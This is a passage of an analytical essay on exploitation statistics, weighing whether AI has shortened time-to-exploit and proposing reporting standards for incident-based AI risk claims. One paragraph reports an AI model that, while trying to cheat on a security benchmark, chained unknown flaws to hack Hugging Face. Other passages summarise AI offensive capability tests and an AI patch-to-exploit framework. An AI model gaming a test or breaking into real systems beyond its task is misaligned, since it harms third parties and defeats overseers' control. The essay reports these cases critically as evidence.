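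Rapid7's third-quarter figures are hard to reconcile. Pogorelec reports a mean of three days and says that 71% of exploitation came within the first week. If the other 29% took at least eight days each, they alone add 2.3 days to the mean. The faster 71% would then have to average about one day, and almost none of the slow cases could have taken much longer than a week. Negative intervals could explain the figures, as could a mean taken over a different set of flaws. In any case, 43 flaws in one quarter are too few to establish a trend.

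### How large the change is

The argument that exploitation has become faster is strongest for the years before 2024. Mandiant's average time-to-exploit, which draws on the firm's own investigations as well as public catalogues, fell by nearly half between 2018–19 and 2021–22 and by far more in 2023. The number of flaws under attack by the time their CVE record appeared more than doubled between 2022 and 2024. Rapid7's count of exploited flaws rose from 71 to 146 in one year. Incident responders have seen flaws go from advisory to mass exploitation within hours, and this happens more often than it used to.

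However, these numbers come from fewer independent observers than the table suggests. Heaton, Kjoelen, Rapid7's annual median and the EUVD series all use CISA's listings, and the Clock and VulnCheck draw on them too. That leaves roughly four organisations collecting data separately (Mandiant, CISA, VulnCheck and Flashpoint), and they also read each other's reports. Most of them added sources or gave the work more staff attention during the period, and nearly all sell something that is worth more if attackers are fast. Garrity's employer does too, but Garrity's reports are among the most sceptical.

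For the years since 2021, the evidence supports a modest change:

- The number of flaws that attackers are known to use by publication day is about 2.3 times as high in the first halves of 2024 and 2025 as in those of 2021 and 2022. The number of published flaws roughly doubled over the same period, so the chance for any one flaw hardly changed. Because new sources account for an unknown part of the growth, the real increase in such attacks could be anywhere from almost nothing to a little over twofold.
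- The delay for the other exploited flaws may have shortened by up to a third. Both Flashpoint's average, after allowing for follow-up, and VulnCheck's median for 2025 and 2026 point to a fall of about that size, but the growing supply of young flaws can explain at least some of VulnCheck's.
- From 2024 to the middle of 2026, the number of flaws exploited within a month of publication did not change by more than chance would allow. Cisco Talos' *Don't swing at everything* (2026), by Cisco's threat research team, also describes the growth in known exploited flaws, 13%, as fairly flat next to the growth in published ones.

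Only Mandiant's series is of much use for 2018 to 2021, a period mostly before the catalogues opened. Time-to-exploit plausibly fell from about two months to about one for the flaws that incident responders see, but how far this applies to other flaws is unknown.

None of these estimates comes close to the Clock's fall from 771 days to zero. CISA's listings since 2023 suggest a typical delay of about a month between a CVE record and the catalogue entry, and VulnCheck's broader list suggests almost three months. Perhaps a quarter of exploited flaws do have a time-to-exploit of zero, and a company can't know in advance which ones. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) goes further than VulnCheck in saying that AI is measurably changing the pace of exploitation.

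The comparisons with equal follow-up end in June 2026, before the jump in CVE records that began in August. If attackers have sped up since then, the 31-day count would not yet show it. The first half-year that includes the jump will complete its 31 days of follow-up at the end of January 2027.

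## Whether AI is the cause

The claim that AI is shortening times-to-exploit has three parts: models make it easier to find flaws and write exploits, attackers use them for this, and attacks therefore come sooner after disclosure. The evidence that models have this capability is now strong. The evidence that attackers use it consists of a small number of well-documented cases, and hardly any evidence links that use to shorter intervals.

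### What models can do

Researchers test capability by asking a model to exploit a flaw or break into a network and counting how often it succeeds. *Certifying Ghosts* points out that in an April 2024 experiment, GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 known flaws when it had their CVE descriptions, but only 7% without them. So at that time AI could have sped up attacks on published flaws but would have helped little with unpublished ones.

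Models have since improved a great deal. In August 2025, AI systems in the final of a competition held by DARPA, the US defence research agency, found 86% of the flaws the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code. They also found 18 real, previously unknown flaws, at roughly $152 per task. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. Still, no model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network before April 2026.

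Such tests show what an attacker with the same model could do, at what price and from what date, but they don't measure time-to-exploit. Time-to-exploit ends when the first attack on a flaw begins, and the simulated network mostly tests what an intruder can do after that. If human attackers were already quick, a model could make break-ins far cheaper without making the first attack happen any sooner. Attackers may also lack the model, since Anthropic at first gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners.

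Epoch AI recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, working with a stronger unreleased model, hacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a security benchmark. The models chained together at least three previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. The incident falls between a test and an attack because the systems were real but no criminal was involved. AI undoubtedly did the work, but because the flaws were unknown, there was no disclosure date from which to measure time-to-exploit.

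### What attackers have done with them

The best-documented criminal case dates from May 2026. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced that the company had for the first time found an attacker using a zero-day exploit it believed was developed with AI's help. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the exploit was a Python program that bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular open-source system administration tool. A criminal group planned to use it in mass attacks, but mistakes in its implementation probably interfered with this plan.

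Google attributed the exploit to AI mainly because of the code's style. CyberScoop reports that the code had textbook documentation, heavy annotation and a severity score that a model had made up. These are good signs that a model wrote the code but weaker signs that a model found the flaw, although Google has high confidence in that too. An attacker can remove most of this evidence by deleting the comments, so the number of known cases is a minimum. That number will also rise if more analysts look for such signs, as the catalogues of exploited flaws grew when more people watched for attacks.

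Even if it were certain that the group used AI, that would not show that AI made it faster without knowing how long the same people would have needed without a model. The flaw was also undisclosed, so there was no public warning to count from, and if Google stopped the campaign in time, there may have been no first attack to count to.

Tools that start from a patch matter more for time-to-exploit. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reported that Google had uncovered an AI framework designed to analyse security patches and generate exploits. Since 2004, attackers have been able to use BinDiff to see what a patch changed, but a person still had to turn the change into an exploit. In the same week, Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) described attackers as shifting to autonomous attacks.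 This is evidence that such tools are in use, but nobody can calculate their effect on the yearly average time-to-exploit without knowing what share of attacks involve them.

AI can also speed up attacks even when the attackers don't use it. In early 2026 Hacktron AI, an autonomous research agent, found CVE-2026-1731, a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access products that let outsiders run commands on them. BeyondTrust published a fix in early February. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that one group of attackers was using the flaw within four days of disclosure, and five more groups were doing so within seven. They stole data and installed cryptocurrency miners, among other things. AI found the flaw, but nothing in the account shows that the attackers used AI, and they may have just read the advisory.

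### The timing

Most of the reported fall in time-to-exploit happened too early for AI agents to have caused it. ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022 and the GPT-4 experiment in April 2024. The Clock's median went from 771 days for the 2018 cohort to 68 for 2021 and 5.3 for 2023, so 99% of the drop in days came before the 2024 cohort. Mandiant's series, which is better evidence, fell by 70 days between 2018–19 and 2025, and 58 of those came by 2023. Grouping flaws by year doesn't hide a later cause, because attackers had already used about half of the Clock's 2023 flaws within a week of publication.

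A supporter of the AI explanation could fairly object that counting in days makes the recent years look unimportant. The Clock's median fell tenfold between the 2023 and 2024 cohorts, from 5.3 days to half a day. But the median was 68 days for both the 2021 and 2022 cohorts, and it fell thirteenfold to reach 5.3 days for 2023, when chatbots could help a person write code but agents could not yet exploit flaws on their own. The later drop is also measured in hours, although most of the dates it is calculated from don't include a time of day.

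A better reply is that an old trend and an AI effect can both be real. *Certifying Ghosts* argues that the window was "already closing before agents arrived" and that agents push it further. The timing doesn't rule this out, but finding the AI effect requires knowing how the older trend would have continued without AI and comparing that with what happened. The Clock's medians fall below its fitted curve, but they already do so in 2023, and the high early values that shape the curve are partly a result of the catalogues opening late. A median that has reached zero can also show little further effect.

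AI could easily have a real effect that is too small to see in these statistics. Suppose attackers take 40 days on average to exploit a flaw, and an AI model cuts this to 5 days for one flaw in ten. The average falls by 0.1 × 35 = 3.5 days, to 36.5, and the median hardly moves. Late CVE records and slow attacks missing from the data shift the published averages by much more.

The fairest measure to use is VulnCheck's 31-day count, which stayed at about 200 per half-year from 2024 to mid-2026. If AI had doubled the number of flaws that attackers exploit within a month, the count would show it, but it would not reveal a 20% increase or one offset by better defence. It also covers little of the period when the strongest models were available, since OpenAI released GPT-5.5 only on 23 April 2026.

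### Google's comparison of 2025 and 2026

Google Threat Intelligence Group made the strongest statement in favour of an AI effect, writing on 30 September 2026 that AI is "measurably changing" the pace of discovery and exploitation. Its analysis, by Robin Grunewald, Supriya Mazumdar and Kelli Vanderlee, covers January 2025 to August 2026. Greig reports that Google counted 141 flaws disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) gives the monthly averages for zero-days, which Google defines as flaws exploited before a public patch. The table lists these averages beside the number of CVE records in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), a dataset built from the CVE Program's files.

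| Monthly average | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CVE records published | 3,980 | 7,110 |
| Exploited flaws | 10.6 | 17.6 |
| of which zero-days | about 8 | about 11 |
| of which n-days | about 3 | about 7 |
| Exploited flaws per 10,000 records | 27 | 25 |

"Pace" here means the number of flaws exploited per month, not the time from disclosure to attack. It rose by two thirds, although the subheading of *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026), by Woollacott, gives "almost 100%". Differences in follow-up time probably don't explain the rise, because attackers had less time to exploit the 2026 flaws than the 2025 ones, which would make the increase look smaller. But the number of published flaws rose by 79%, so the chance that attackers would exploit any given flaw did not go up.

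Google attributes most of the growth to n-days. It says it is "possible" that attackers find it easier to use AI on patches, advisories and proof-of-concept code than to look for new zero-days, and this is the only part of its analysis that links AI to attackers. The growth in n-days fits this explanation, since models should help most with published patches. It also fits the simpler explanation that attackers had more published flaws to choose from. The averages imply 30 to 40 n-days in 2025 and about 50 in the eight months of 2026, so the monthly rate grew 2 to 2.5 times while the number of records grew 1.8 times. With so few cases, chance could account for the difference.

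The number of zero-days grew less, from about eight a month to eleven in 2026. August alone had 22, and without it the average would be between nine and ten.

The analysis compares AI with other sources only on the flaws they find, not on attacks. Half of the flaws that Google judged likely to be AI discoveries let an outsider run code remotely, against 26% of the others. Google rated 58% of the likely AI discoveries as medium risk and 39% as low, compared with 28% and 69% for the rest. It attributes much of this difference to researchers pointing their agents at critical software rather than scanning everything. Google also says that public data undercount AI discoveries. Some must therefore be in the comparison group, which would make the true difference larger than it looks.

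The number of flaws that Google rated high-risk rose from 131 in January to 350 in August. According to Woollacott, Google attributes the increase to a wider pool of affected vendors and to vendors who publish many flaws at once. It describes the exploitation of AI-found flaws as an early indicator, not an established trend. So AI is changing how flaws are found, according to Google, but the claim that it is changing how they are exploited is still mostly a plausible guess.

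VulnCheck's flat count and Google's rising one do not necessarily conflict. Google's 141 flaws are a much smaller selection than the 495 newly exploited flaws VulnCheck recorded in the first half of 2026. Google's count also includes July and August, which VulnCheck's report does not cover. VulnCheck's total rose too, by 10% over the previous half-year.

### More than 100,000 CVE records

The number of published flaws is a separate signal, and AI's role in it is much clearer. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported the milestone on 18 November. Epoch AI's table has about 109,300 records for 2026 as of 5 December, compared with 47,800 for all of 2025. The monthly count rose from 4,417 in February to 17,223 in November.

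CVE counts also rise when more organisations issue CVE numbers, or when existing issuers start numbering flaws they used to leave out. Epoch AI notes that Linux became an issuer in February 2024 and began numbering thousands of bug fixes. Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* dates an earlier acceleration in the total to October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. It also reports that only 24 of the 100 most prolific issuers had measurably sped up in the previous 18 months, though the analysis seems to predate the summer's jump.

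*The 2026 Vulnerability Forecast Update*, written for FIRST, says that some of the largest increases were administrative (Gamblin and Leverett, 2026). *The First CVE Wave* compares issuers' output with their output a year earlier (Garrity, 2026).

| Issuer | Growth in records | Likely reasons |
|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | 3,119% | It numbers flaws that no other issuer has taken on, including a backlog |
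| Chrome | 563% | Consistent with AI-assisted discovery |
| GitHub | 449% (Gamblin and Leverett) or 476% (Garrity) | More staff, late numbering of old flaws, more reports |
| Mozilla | 157% | AI-assisted discovery; Anthropic's Mythos helped to find 271 bugs for one Firefox release |

The causes are hard to separate. On GitHub, for example, vulnerability reports quadrupled between the last quarter of 2025 and the first of 2026, while the number of people submitting them more than doubled, according to Cyber Daily's *AI revolution?* (2026). Some of those people presumably used AI, and GitHub needed a larger team to handle the reports.

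Epoch AI's breakdown by organisation singles out 21 issuers, including Microsoft, Google, Apple, Linux and Mozilla. Before Anthropic announced Mythos in April, their monthly record was about 490 flaws of high or critical severity. They published around 1,550 in June and around 2,500 in July. New issuers can't explain that increase, because all 21 were issuing CVE numbers before 2026.

The breakdown also allows a rough estimate of how much of the surge is administrative. All issuers together published an average of about 1,630 high and critical flaws a month in 2025 and about 5,420 in July 2026, an increase of about 3,800. The 21 organisations supplied at least 2,000 of that increase, or a little over half. AI probably accounts for most of their share, but Epoch AI cautions that more people have also become interested in hunting for bugs. The rest of the increase comes from AI, new issuers,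 late numbering and the growth of software, in unknown proportions.

None of this is evidence of faster attacks, and it distorts the statistics used to look for them. Suppose that in every half-year attackers exploit 200 new flaws within a month of publication. By Zero Day Clock's counts, vendors and others published about 24,000 records in the first half of 2025 and 36,000 in the first half of 2026, so the share exploited within a month would fall from 0.83% to 0.56%. Six months at November's pace would bring 103,000 records and a share of 0.19%, more than three quarters below the first half of 2025, with no change in the attacks.

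VulnCheck's ratio of newly exploited flaws to newly published ones has fallen in the same way, from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.9% in the first half of 2025 (the figure in VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report*, 2026) and 1.4% a year later. Someone could quote this ratio to play down the threat, but it is as misleading as the Clock's median. The surge also lowers medians like VulnCheck's, which group flaws by the date of the first attack. In that case, AI would have lowered the median through the work of defenders, without making any attacker faster.

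Wider permission to issue CVE numbers may have raised the number of catalogue listings, although Zero Day Clock, which no longer divides one count by the other, holds that it did not. VulnCheck found that the growth in exploited flaws since 2024 closely matches the growth in listed WordPress plugin flaws, which began after three security companies started issuing CVE numbers for plugin flaws on a large scale. A catalogue of CVE numbers can list an exploited plugin flaw only once the flaw has a number.

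Security companies also disagree about whether AI-found flaws are more likely to be exploited. VulnCheck matched 1,061 of them with its catalogue and found 14 under attack, or 1.3%, which it considers about the same as the 1.4% for all flaws. Securin's *Don't Judge an AI-Discovered CVE by Its Category* found 4 of 185 under attack, or 2.2%, and reports that AI-found flaws are 4.2 times as likely to be exploited as other 2026 flaws.

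Much of the disagreement comes from the baselines. VulnCheck's 1.4% counts every flaw first seen under attack in the half-year, including flaws that are years old. Counting only the 200 or so that attackers used within a month of publication gives a baseline of about 0.6%, close to Securin's 0.5%. Against that baseline, attackers used VulnCheck's AI-found flaws at more than twice the normal rate. Some of the AI-found flaws may have been public for longer than the flaws in the baseline, which would inflate their rate. Researchers also point their agents at widely used software, which attackers prefer too. Almost all of these flaws were found by people who reported them, so we can learn little from these rates about attackers who use AI and report nothing.

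### The argument about the Cyber Resilience Act

*Certifying Ghosts* applies the figures to the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. The Act requires manufacturers to assess risks, handle flaws and ship updates, but a product is checked only once, when it goes on sale, unless the maker later changes it substantially. Mayoral-Vilches argues that this works only under four conditions: finding flaws takes scarce human skill, a product's exploitable flaws are knowable on the day it ships, exploitation is rare enough to stand out, and fixes arrive before attacks. He argues that AI agents strain the first condition and that the other three no longer hold because of them.

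Time-to-exploit data bear mainly on the condition that fixes arrive before attacks. Mayoral-Vilches concedes that they don't show AI caused the fall, but that doesn't matter for this condition, because a customer attacked before an update arrives is exposed whether or not the attacker used AI. The argument does need the interval between disclosure and attack to be short, though, and for most flaws it isn't. About 98.5% of the flaws in the Clock's data have no recorded attack. By VulnCheck's count, about three fifths of the flaws that do have one had been public for more than a month before the first evidence of an attack. Scheduled updates fail against a minority of flaws, which is a serious weakness in the Act but not a reason to call patching an "unwinnable race".

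The dates also fit poorly with the claim that AI overtook the law. The European Commission proposed the Act in September 2022, and the Clock's median had already fallen from 771 days to 68 by then. If that fall was real, fixes were already falling behind attackers when officials wrote the proposal, and the drafters missed a trend unrelated to AI agents.

The argument about whether flaws are knowable on the day of sale doesn't depend on time-to-exploit figures. The argument is that an agent can find an unknown flaw in a finished product for around $100, so a certificate may be out of date within weeks. Capability tests support this directly. The claim that exploitation has become too common to stand out has the least support. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ меняет поиск уязвимостей*, a Russian account of Google's analysis, puts the exploited share at one flaw in 431. Mayoral-Vilches treats the claim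 partly as a prediction, which will fail if the Act's reporting rule still works in 2028.

Some remedies depend more than others on AI being the cause. Faster updates help against any quick attacker, with or without AI. But Mayoral-Vilches also wants regulators to assess products against a regularly updated model of what attackers can do, and to reopen certificates when those capabilities change materially. This makes sense if advances in AI drive the danger to products already on sale, and evidence for that has to come from capability tests and from attacks like the one in May. A regulator who relied on the Clock's curve instead might reopen certificates because a catalogue had added a new source.

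Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, and the paper presents the company's agent software as both a threat and a defence. In the company's tests, its defensive agent cut an attacking agent's success rate from 79% to 14% on a humanoid robot and from 75% to 8% on a lawn mower. The tests show that such a defence can work on two machines, but they don't measure how many attackers are using agents against products like these.

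## What standards AI risk claims from incident data should meet

An AI risk claim based on incident counts depends on who noticed the incidents, how they dated them and whether they kept counting in the same way. Health statisticians have had this problem for decades. An internal review in 1998 found that global vaccination rates seemed to be falling. Danovaro-Holliday, Gacic-Dobo and colleagues (2021), in *Compliance of WHO and UNICEF estimates of national immunization coverage (WUENIC)*, explain that there was no real decline. India, Indonesia and Bangladesh had switched from administrative records to household surveys, which gave lower figures, and these countries were large enough to lower the world average.

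### Rules from health research

In 2014 the World Health Organization convened a group to write rules for publishing similar estimates in health. Its 18-item checklist, GATHER, appears in Stevens, Alkema and colleagues (2016), *Guidelines for Accurate and Transparent Health Estimates Reporting*. Under GATHER, publishers should define what they measure, name their funders, and list their criteria for including data along with every ad hoc exclusion. They should describe each data source and its likely biases, and release the inputs as a spreadsheet or similar file instead of a PDF. They should also explain every step of the analysis, give an uncertainty range, state which kinds of error the range leaves out, and explain why a new estimate differs from the last one.

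Almost all of this applies to exploitation data, though the items on age and sex would become items on product type and severity. The funding item matters more here than in health, because most publishers of time-to-exploit figures sell security products.

A second checklist, RECORD, covers research that uses records collected for other purposes, such as insurance claims, so it fits a series built on vulnerability catalogues even more closely. In *The REporting of studies Conducted using Observational Routinely-collected health Data (RECORD) Statement*, Benchimol, Smeeth and colleagues (2015) ask researchers to name their databases in the title or abstract and to state there if they linked them. They also suggest a diagram showing how many cases remain after each link, and ask researchers to discuss whether the inclusion rules changed over time.

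Under RECORD, studies should also report the exact rule that makes someone a case, and any test of that rule. In one of its model examples, a Canadian study of inflammatory bowel disease, a child who had had an endoscopy counted as a patient after four outpatient visits or two hospital stays for the disease within three years. A child who had not had an endoscopy needed seven visits or three stays. The researchers had checked the rule in several groups of patients. The Zero Day Clock's method pages give its rule, which counts a flaw as exploited if CISA or VulnCheck lists it, but they do not include a check of how often the listings are right.

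Both checklists are about disclosure, and neither guarantees a good number. Stevens and colleagues say that compliance does not indicate a study's quality, but disclosure does let other people find mistakes. Because one project publishes a list of its inputs, Muñoz Laguna, Puhan and colleagues (2023), in *Certainty of the Global Burden of Disease 2019 Modelled Prevalence Estimates*, could recheck 72 studies behind its figures for back pain, neck pain and knee arthritis in five countries. One study listed as Australian was actually Austrian. Two of the Australian studies put the share of people with low back pain over 12 months at 2.9% and 54.8%, and much of that gap comes from how each study defined the condition.

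Muñoz Laguna and colleagues used the GRADE system to rate the certainty of the project's estimates as low. According to *Developing WHO guidelines*, an article on evidence from mathematical models, GRADE rates certainty as high, moderate, low or very low, with randomised trials starting at high and observational studies at low. Raters then lower the rating for bias in the studies, imprecise or conflicting results, evidence that addresses the question only indirectly, and signs that unwelcome results went unpublished. A large effect or one that grows with the dose can raise the rating, according to *Assessing causality in epidemiology*.

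Under GRADE, the claim that AI has shortened time-to-exploit would start at low certainty because nobody ran an experiment. It would then drop to very low because the catalogues changed during the counting period, listing dates stand in for attack dates, and estimates for 2025 range from minus 7 to 120 days. GRADE was designed for medical decisions, so using it here is a loose analogy, but its raters judge the certainty of the evidence separately from the strength of the recommendation, which AI risk claims badly need. This lets a health body urge people to act and admit in the same document that the evidence is weak.

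### AI incident collections

The best-known collections of AI incidents depend on the press. Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, and most reports are news articles. Editors decide whether an article describes harm or near harm involving an AI system. The OECD runs a monitor that uses software to find AI incidents in news from around the world. A harm that no journalist writes about is unlikely to appear in either collection. If 2,000 harmful events happen every year and journalists cover 5% of them one year and 10% the next, the count doubles from 100 to 200.

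The delay in these counts is measurable. Stanford University's annual AI Index takes its incident counts from the AI Incident Database. The 2024 edition gave 123 incidents for 2023. The 2025 edition gave 233 for 2024 and reported a rise of 56.4%, which implies that the 2023 count had grown to 149. Editors had added about 26 incidents to 2023, or 21%, in a year. The 56.4% therefore compares a 2023 count that had an extra year of additions with a 2024 count that did not. Comparing the counts first reported for each year, 123 and 233, gives a rise of 89%.

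So unequal follow-up, which makes time-to-exploit look worse, makes growth in AI incidents look milder. But neither percentage measures how much AI harm grew, because journalists were also paying more attention to AI and more people may have been submitting reports.

Definitions have also changed. The 2023 edition of the AI Index used a different collection, the AIAAIC repository, which had 260 incidents and controversies for 2021. The growth rate in the 2024 edition implies about 93 incidents for 2022. Someone who combined the numbers from the two editions would wrongly conclude that AI incidents fell by almost two thirds in a year, repeating the vaccination mistake.

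The AI Incident Database also revised its rules. McGregor, Paeth and Lam proposed in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022) that editors file a risk with no harmful event as an "issue" and group near-repeats involving the same system as "variants" of one incident. Grouping is sensible because a single chatbot can fail in the same way thousands of times. But it makes the incident total depend on how editors group failures, which is the abstraction bias that Christey and Martin described for software flaws in 2013.

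The AI Incident Database is better than most vulnerability catalogues in two ways. It links every incident to its source reports, and it offers dated copies of the whole database for download.

### A standard in ten parts

The table turns the errors described so far into requirements for anyone who bases a claim about AI risk on incident data.

| Requirement | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Define the start and end events, and name them in the chart's title | Readers take a catalogue listing, or published code, for an attack |
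| Give a source for every date, and say how precise it is | Placeholder and misfiled dates stay in the data |
| Publish the admission rules and the days on which they changed | A new sensor network looks like a wave of attacks |
| Follow every cohort for the same number of days | Recent years look too fast in an average and too quiet in a count |
| Count independent observers, not lists | Copied entries pass for confirmation |
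| Give an uncertainty interval, and say what it leaves out | A figure from 44 cases looks as solid as one from 600 |
| Publish the data and the code | Nobody outside can find the mistakes |
| Keep dated snapshots and a log of revisions | A figure changes while its name and date stay the same |
| Score forecasts against a simple rival | A curve gets credit for fitting the past |
| Make causal claims separately, with their own evidence | A trend that began before AI agents becomes proof of what they did |

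Much of this comes from GATHER and RECORD. The counting of observers, the dated snapshots and the scored forecasts go beyond them.

Uncertainty intervals are easy to misuse because they can leave out important sources of error. In the Zero Day Clock's table for spring 2026, 68% of 44 flaws counted as zero-days. If chance were the only source of error, the 95% interval would run from about 53% to 80%. By September the site's chart showed 28%, far below that range. The two figures cover different sets of flaws, and no formula for sampling error accounts for a change in what a publisher counts. Stevens and colleagues are right to ask publishers which errors their interval ignores.

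Dropping a source and recalculating can help estimate some of those errors. In their CIRCL study, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy dropped the messaging posts that a language model had classified. For flaws exploited before a patch, the median delay stayed at 7.6 days. For flaws patched first, the median gap shrank from 188 days to 128. Readers can therefore trust the first median to be much more stable than the second.

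Heaton's article on CISA's catalogue shows the need for snapshots. The August version, with "nine months old" in its title, gave the median of 272 days for 1,656 flaws. In October, Heaton changed the title to *The vulnerability that gets you is eight months old* and the median to 242 days for 1,732 flaws, but the page still carries the date 4 August. Two people can therefore cite the article by the same date and correctly report different medians.

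The number of flaws that CISA listed more than a year after publication rose only from about 777 to 780, so almost all of the 76 added flaws must have been less than a year old when listed. Adding them cut the median by 30 days in two months. The same drop would occur if CISA had more new flaws to list and attackers worked at the same speed as before.

Bonhomme and Dulaunoy show that two people can meet most of the standard. They published their measurement scripts, the result for each flaw and its supporting record, the exact version of the software, and notes on every run and the decisions between runs. With those notes, an outsider can follow their four corrections.

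### Three claims

In early 2026, the original Zero Day Clock projected that time-to-exploit would reach one minute in 2028. A redesigned site had replaced it by September, and the scores below refer to the new site's front page. The AI Index claims that AI incidents rose by 56.4% in 2024.

| Requirement | Original Clock projection | Redesigned Clock | AI Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined events | No: two definitions at once | Yes: labelled as listing dates | Partly: harm and near harm together |
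| Source for every date | Partly: shares per source | Partly: names the catalogues | Yes: reports linked to each incident |
| Admission rules | Partly: no dates of changes | Partly: states some blind spots | Partly: rules public, press coverage unknown |
| Equal follow-up | No | Yes for recent years | No |
| Independent observers | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted |
| Uncertainty | None | Partly: marks some changes as noise | None |
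| Data and code | Partly: public sources and a guide | Partly: public sources | Partly: public data |
| Snapshots and revision log | No | None on the front page | Partly: dated copies of the database |
| Scored forecast | No | No forecast | No forecast |
| Causes kept apart | No: AI results beside the medians | Mostly | Mostly |

The original projection does not fully meet any of the ten standards. Its worst failures are the lack of equal follow-up and the unscored forecast, because they produced the headline. Zero Day Clock did acknowledge that slow attacks were missing from its data for recent years, but it put this on the page of signatories, below the names and quotations. Jericho complained about this placement and also responded to the site's call for open-source defensive tools, writing, "Share all the raw data used to generate this site please."

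Zero Day Clock's redesign is much better, and some of its improvements are small and easy to make. The site now labels some changes in its chart of weekly attacks as indistinguishable from noise. It warns that a flaw missing from the honeypot data "was not observed, which is not the same as not attacked". It also says that 84% of the 2026 listings name the technology outright and that readers should treat the smallest categories as indicative. It still doesn't show how many separate observers its data comes from, and it credits the EU's catalogue as a source alongside CISA's, although the EU's mostly copies CISA's.

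The AI Index claim rests on good records but a poor comparison. Its main fault is easy to fix, since anyone with the dated copies of the AI Incident Database could compare each year's count at the same length of time after that year ended. The 2024 edition also usefully cautioned that growing awareness of AI's harms probably explains some of the rise in reports.

### The audit

Zero Day Clock dates the audit of its original series to 11 May 2026 and attributes it to "an independent agent with no prior project context", presumably an AI agent. The audit page lists eight checks, all passed. (The signatories page says nine out of nine.)

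Three of the checks compare the number of exploited flaws, the yearly medians and means, and the zero-day shares with expected values. Three more confirm that the calculation follows the site's rules for assigning flaws to years, treating same-day cases and defining a zero-day. The last two confirm that the fitted curve has an R² of at least 0.98 and that the projected milestones match the curve's output.

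It is worth having an agent that did not work on the project rebuild the numbers. This would catch a mistyped formula or a rule somebody forgot to apply, and such an agent is a better checker than the person who wrote the code. But the guide to rebuilding the numbers also prints the expected results, so a checker who got a different answer would know which way to adjust. Also, none of the eight checks compares a date with anything that happened outside the database.

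Statisticians distinguish reproduction (getting the same answer from the same data) from validity (the answer describes what it is supposed to describe). The Clock's audit tested only reproduction. CIRCL's first measurement, which counted exploit publications as attacks, would have passed similar checks. Zero Day Clock confused the two in an early version of its method page, where it said that anyone could verify a time-to-exploit by comparing the NVD's date with the exploit source's timestamp. That comparison shows that Epp copied both dates correctly, but it can't show that an attack took place on the day of the timestamp.

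To test the dataset's validity, a checker could start by drawing 100 of the 3,500 flaws at random. The checker would look for the earliest report of an attack on each flaw in advisories, incident write-ups and stored traffic, then compare its date with the one in the dataset. If 30 of the 100 dates were off by more than a week, the true share in the full dataset would probably be between about 21% and 39%. At half an hour per flaw, the work would take a little over a week. An AI agent could do much of it, and perhaps trace all 3,500, if given that task instead of a list of expected values.

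Another test needs no research. The auditor runs the procedure on made-up data in which attackers behave the same way every year and checks whether a trend appears. The procedure fails this test, because the unchanging attackers in the earlier example went from a mean of 494 days to minus 3 under the Clock's kind of calculation. A third test, which requires old snapshots of the data, compares a cohort's median then and now. If the 2022 cohort's median was a few days at the end of 2022 and is 68 days now, the latest cohort's median of zero is suspect too.

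### Warnings and rigour

One objection to these standards is that meeting them takes time, and a warning that arrives after the damage is useless. Joe Sullivan, a former security chief at Facebook and Uber, wrote in support of the Clock that the hardest part of the job was always "creating urgency before the breach, not after". A rule that demanded open data for everything would also exclude evidence that can't be published, such as claims data from the cyber insurer Coalition. Tiago Henriques of Coalition, another signatory, says that the company sees attackers getting faster when it underwrites policies and handles claims. Its claims data would be a source independent of the catalogues, and an insurer has good reason to count carefully.

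This objection is right about warnings. Whether to act on one depends on the chance that it is correct (p), the loss that acting would prevent (L) and the cost of acting (C). Acting makes sense if

p × L > C

Suppose a company can take an administration page off the open internet for 10,000 euros, and a break-in through that page would cost it 2 million. It should do so if there is more than a 0.5% chance that this prevents a break-in. Very weak evidence can therefore be enough, and waiting for an uncertainty interval would be silly.

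The easiest parts of the standard to meet don't delay a warning. Epp could have added a sentence beside the chart saying that the 2026 figure rests on 44 flaws, most of them dated by when a catalogue listed them, and will rise as slower attacks appear. The warning would have been just as early and harder to misquote, which matters because people keep repeating such numbers after they have been corrected. Strike, for example, led with the one-minute figure and mentioned the Clock's revised method only further down the page. A more careful comparison also sometimes gives more cause for alarm, as the AI Index shows.

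**A company's patch deadline** needs stronger evidence than a warning does, because staff will work to it every week. It doesn't need evidence of a trend, but the company has to know how attacks on products like its own are spread over the days after a flaw is published. For a single flaw, an entry in a catalogue of exploited flaws, such as CISA's KEV, may be enough. runZero's *Making CISA KEV actionable* calls the KEV list an "operational signal" that should lead to action in a particular setting, rather than a compliance checklist.

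In Heaton's updated table, CISA listed 13.3% of the flaws on or before the day of publication, 11.6% after one to seven days and 7.5% after eight to 30 days. By a rough calculation, cutting a patching deadline from 30 days to seven would mean patching another 7.5% of the flaws before CISA lists them. Cutting it from seven days to the same day would add at most 11.6% and cause far more broken systems and overtime. Both shares would be larger for recent flaws, since the table includes CISA's old backlog. Attacks begin before listings, so some patches would still come too late. A company can accept these limitations if it reviews the deadline each year.

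**A safety threshold** is a rule, set in advance, that a certain reading triggers a certain action. An AI developer might promise to restrict a model once exploitation passes some level, or a regulator might order it to. Whether the threshold is crossed depends heavily on how time-to-exploit is defined. A trigger at a median of one day would already have been met for the 2024 cohort in the Clock's data, but VulnCheck's median for the first half of 2026 was still 80 days.

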